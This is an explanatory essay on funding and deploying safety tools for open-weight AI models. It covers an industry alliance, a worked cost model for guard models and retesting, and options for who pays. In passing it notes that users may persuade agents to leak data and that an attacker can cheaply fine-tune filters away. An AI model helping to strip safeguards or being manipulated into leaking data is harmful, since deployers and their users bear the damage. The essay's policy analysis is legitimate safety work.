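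NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists more than 100 partners and several contributions. NVIDIA supplies NOOA, a framework for building AI agents whose behaviour is easier to test, trace and audit. HPE contributes to a system that verifies agents' identities so that only authorised agents can reach a company's resources. Microsoft contributes a system that uses a team of agents to find software flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Hugging Face contributes Safetensors, a file format for weights that prevents a downloaded model from running hidden code.

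Most of these tools protect a deployer from attackers, faulty agents or bad software. They don't make a model more likely to refuse a criminal's request, but they can still limit harm. For example, an agent without access to a customer database can't leak it, even if a user persuades it to try.

The announcement doesn't commit any partner to maintaining the tools for a fixed period. Some of the tools already have a host elsewhere. For example, Hugging Face has offered Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) welcomes the Alliance. The Linux Foundation has long managed shared software, but joining the Alliance doesn't make it responsible for every member's contribution.

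The Alliance also has a political purpose. It asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns against blanket restrictions on them. Nvidia sells chips, so it has a reason to support the tools for years, but also to prefer tools that encourage adoption over research that might justify withholding a model.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the partner list, although they make many of the strongest open-weight models. Outsiders can build tools for those models because the weights are public, but they can't learn from the weights alone what the developers found in their own safety tests.

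### What protection costs one organisation

Suppose an organisation runs an open-weight model for its customers and adds a published guard model. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each active weight. The guard model therefore increases the computing by about

*extra share = (guard model's active weights ÷ main model's active weights) × share of tokens screened*

Every number in this list is an assumption:

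- The main model has 40 billion active weights, the guard model has 4 billion, and the guard model reads every token.
- The main model's computing costs $0.20 per conversation.
- The organisation retests the system six times a year, after updates to either model or to the connected tools. Each round takes 50 hours of staff time at $80 an hour and $1,000 of computing, or $5,000 in total.
- The guard model flags 0.5% of conversations, and a reviewer paid $80 an hour spends six minutes on each, which costs $8.

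With these assumptions, the guard model adds 4/40 × 1 = 10% to the computing cost. The table gives the yearly costs for organisations of three assumed sizes.

| Yearly cost | 100,000 conversations | 1 million conversations | 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's computing | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Guard model's computing | $2,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Retesting | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
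| Reviewing flagged cases | $4,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Total for protection | $36,000 | $90,000 | $630,000 |
| Protection as a share of the main model's computing | 180% | 45% | 32% |

The smallest organisation spends more on protection than on running the model, and most of the protection spending goes on retesting. It will be tempted to skip the tests, especially since the model will seem to work well without them.

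For the larger organisations, the cost depends heavily on how often the guard model flags conversations. If it flagged 2% of them instead of 0.5%, the middle organisation's review bill would rise from $40,000 to $160,000, and its protection would cost more than the main model's computing. Spending less time on each case would save money but might make the review worthless. Chakravorti argues that people who check an AI system need the time, records and authority to overrule it, and that claims about AI's productivity can be exaggerated when they ignore the cost of checking.

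The 10% figure for computing could be too low or too high. A guard model that reasons before it decides, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, also generates tokens, which the formula leaves out. The percentage is also higher when the main model is small. The same guard model would add 80% to the computing for a main model with 5 billion active weights, although its cost in dollars would be no higher.

A deployer could cut computing costs by screening only part of the traffic or by running a cheaper check first. Anthropic's latest filters probably add less than 1% to the cost of running its model, because most exchanges get only a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced. Anyone with the weights could build a similar check, but would have to train a new one for each model being screened.

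Sharing would save the most money on retesting. If 1,000 organisations of the smallest size each spent $30,000 a year on it, they would spend a total of $30 million a year, more than ROOST raised for its first four years. A shared laboratory could test popular combinations of main model and guard model once and publish the results. Each deployer would still have to test its own fine-tuning, instructions and connected tools. If shared tests replaced half the work, which is another assumption, the 1,000 organisations would save $15 million a year.

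The deployer pays these costs every year, whereas an attacker may need to spend only about $50 once to teach a filtered model the dangerous material it lacks. The deployer's spending doesn't stop that attacker, but it protects the deployer's own service and its users.

### Who could pay in the long run

Supporters of shared safety tools often cite open-source software, whose code anyone can use and improve, as a precedent. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer* compares ROOST's ambitions to how open-source tools transformed cybersecurity in the 1980s and 1990s. Nvidia wants companies and governments to invest in shared data, tests and attack simulators, as earlier generations invested in open-source software.

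Useful free software can struggle to pay for its upkeep. OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up data, is an example from outside security. Its *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) reports that it needed $140,000 to $160,000 a year to keep one general-purpose developer, and that the available grants were increasingly unlikely to cover this. Funders preferred clearly defined technical work with milestones. Keeping a guard model up to date has no final milestone, because attacks continue. At $150,000 per developer, ROOST's $7 million a year would pay for about 45 developers if it had no other expenses.

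The comparison with software is also imperfect, because deployers have less reason to pay for safeguards than for ordinary security unless the law or their customers hold them responsible. A company that ignores a flaw in its web server may be the next victim, so it has a strong reason to install the fix. When its chatbot helps a customer write a scam, the scam usually harms someone other than the company.

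Philanthropy is good at starting safety tools because a foundation can pay for a tool that has no commercial market. ROOST shows that foundations and companies will pool their money. But grants end, and a foundation may prefer funding a new project to renewing support for a tool that already works.

Developers know their models best and could test them once for everyone. With each release, they could publish a guard model, a set of tests and the known weaknesses. It is harder to ask them to maintain all this for years, particularly when other companies earn the revenue and the developer has moved on to a newer model. One per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue would have been about $1 million, enough to pay for roughly seven software developers at OpenRefine's rate. Z.ai could afford more now with investors' money, but a rival that spent nothing on this work could charge less.

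Governments have the best reason to pay for work that benefits everyone. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, and much of that benefit goes to people who never paid for the software. They also want governments to deploy safeguards and invest in society's resilience. CAISI and AISI already test open-weight models at public expense. A public institute can keep some test questions secret, as CAISI does, so that developers can't train their models to pass. But a new government can cut the institute's budget or change what it examines.

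Cloud hosts are in the best position to pay for the daily work. A company that runs Kimi K3 for hundreds of customers earns money from each request, can spread the cost of testing across those customers, and can update a filter for all of them at once. But customers can switch to a host that charges less because it does no screening, and some choose an open-weight model to avoid being monitored. Sacra notes that some American hosts offer Kimi K3 with no data retention, so those hosts can't review an account's activity over several weeks.

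Deployers could pool their money. If 1,000 of them each paid $5,000 a year, they would raise $5 million, not much less than ROOST's yearly budget. But a published tool also helps deployers who don't pay, so each can wait for others to fund it. Paying members could get benefits that others don't, such as help with installation or early warning of new attacks, although withholding warnings from non-members would leave their users exposed.

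The most workable arrangement is probably for governments to pay for common tests and for cloud hosts to pay for maintaining guard models and include the cost in their prices. Developers would supply test results and a first set of tools at release, and philanthropy would cover subjects with no commercial market, such as child safety. Deployers would still pay to test their own changes and review their own flagged cases, because nobody else knows what their system should be allowed to do. An organisation that runs the model on its own machines would benefit from the shared tests and tools but would need staff to install the updates.
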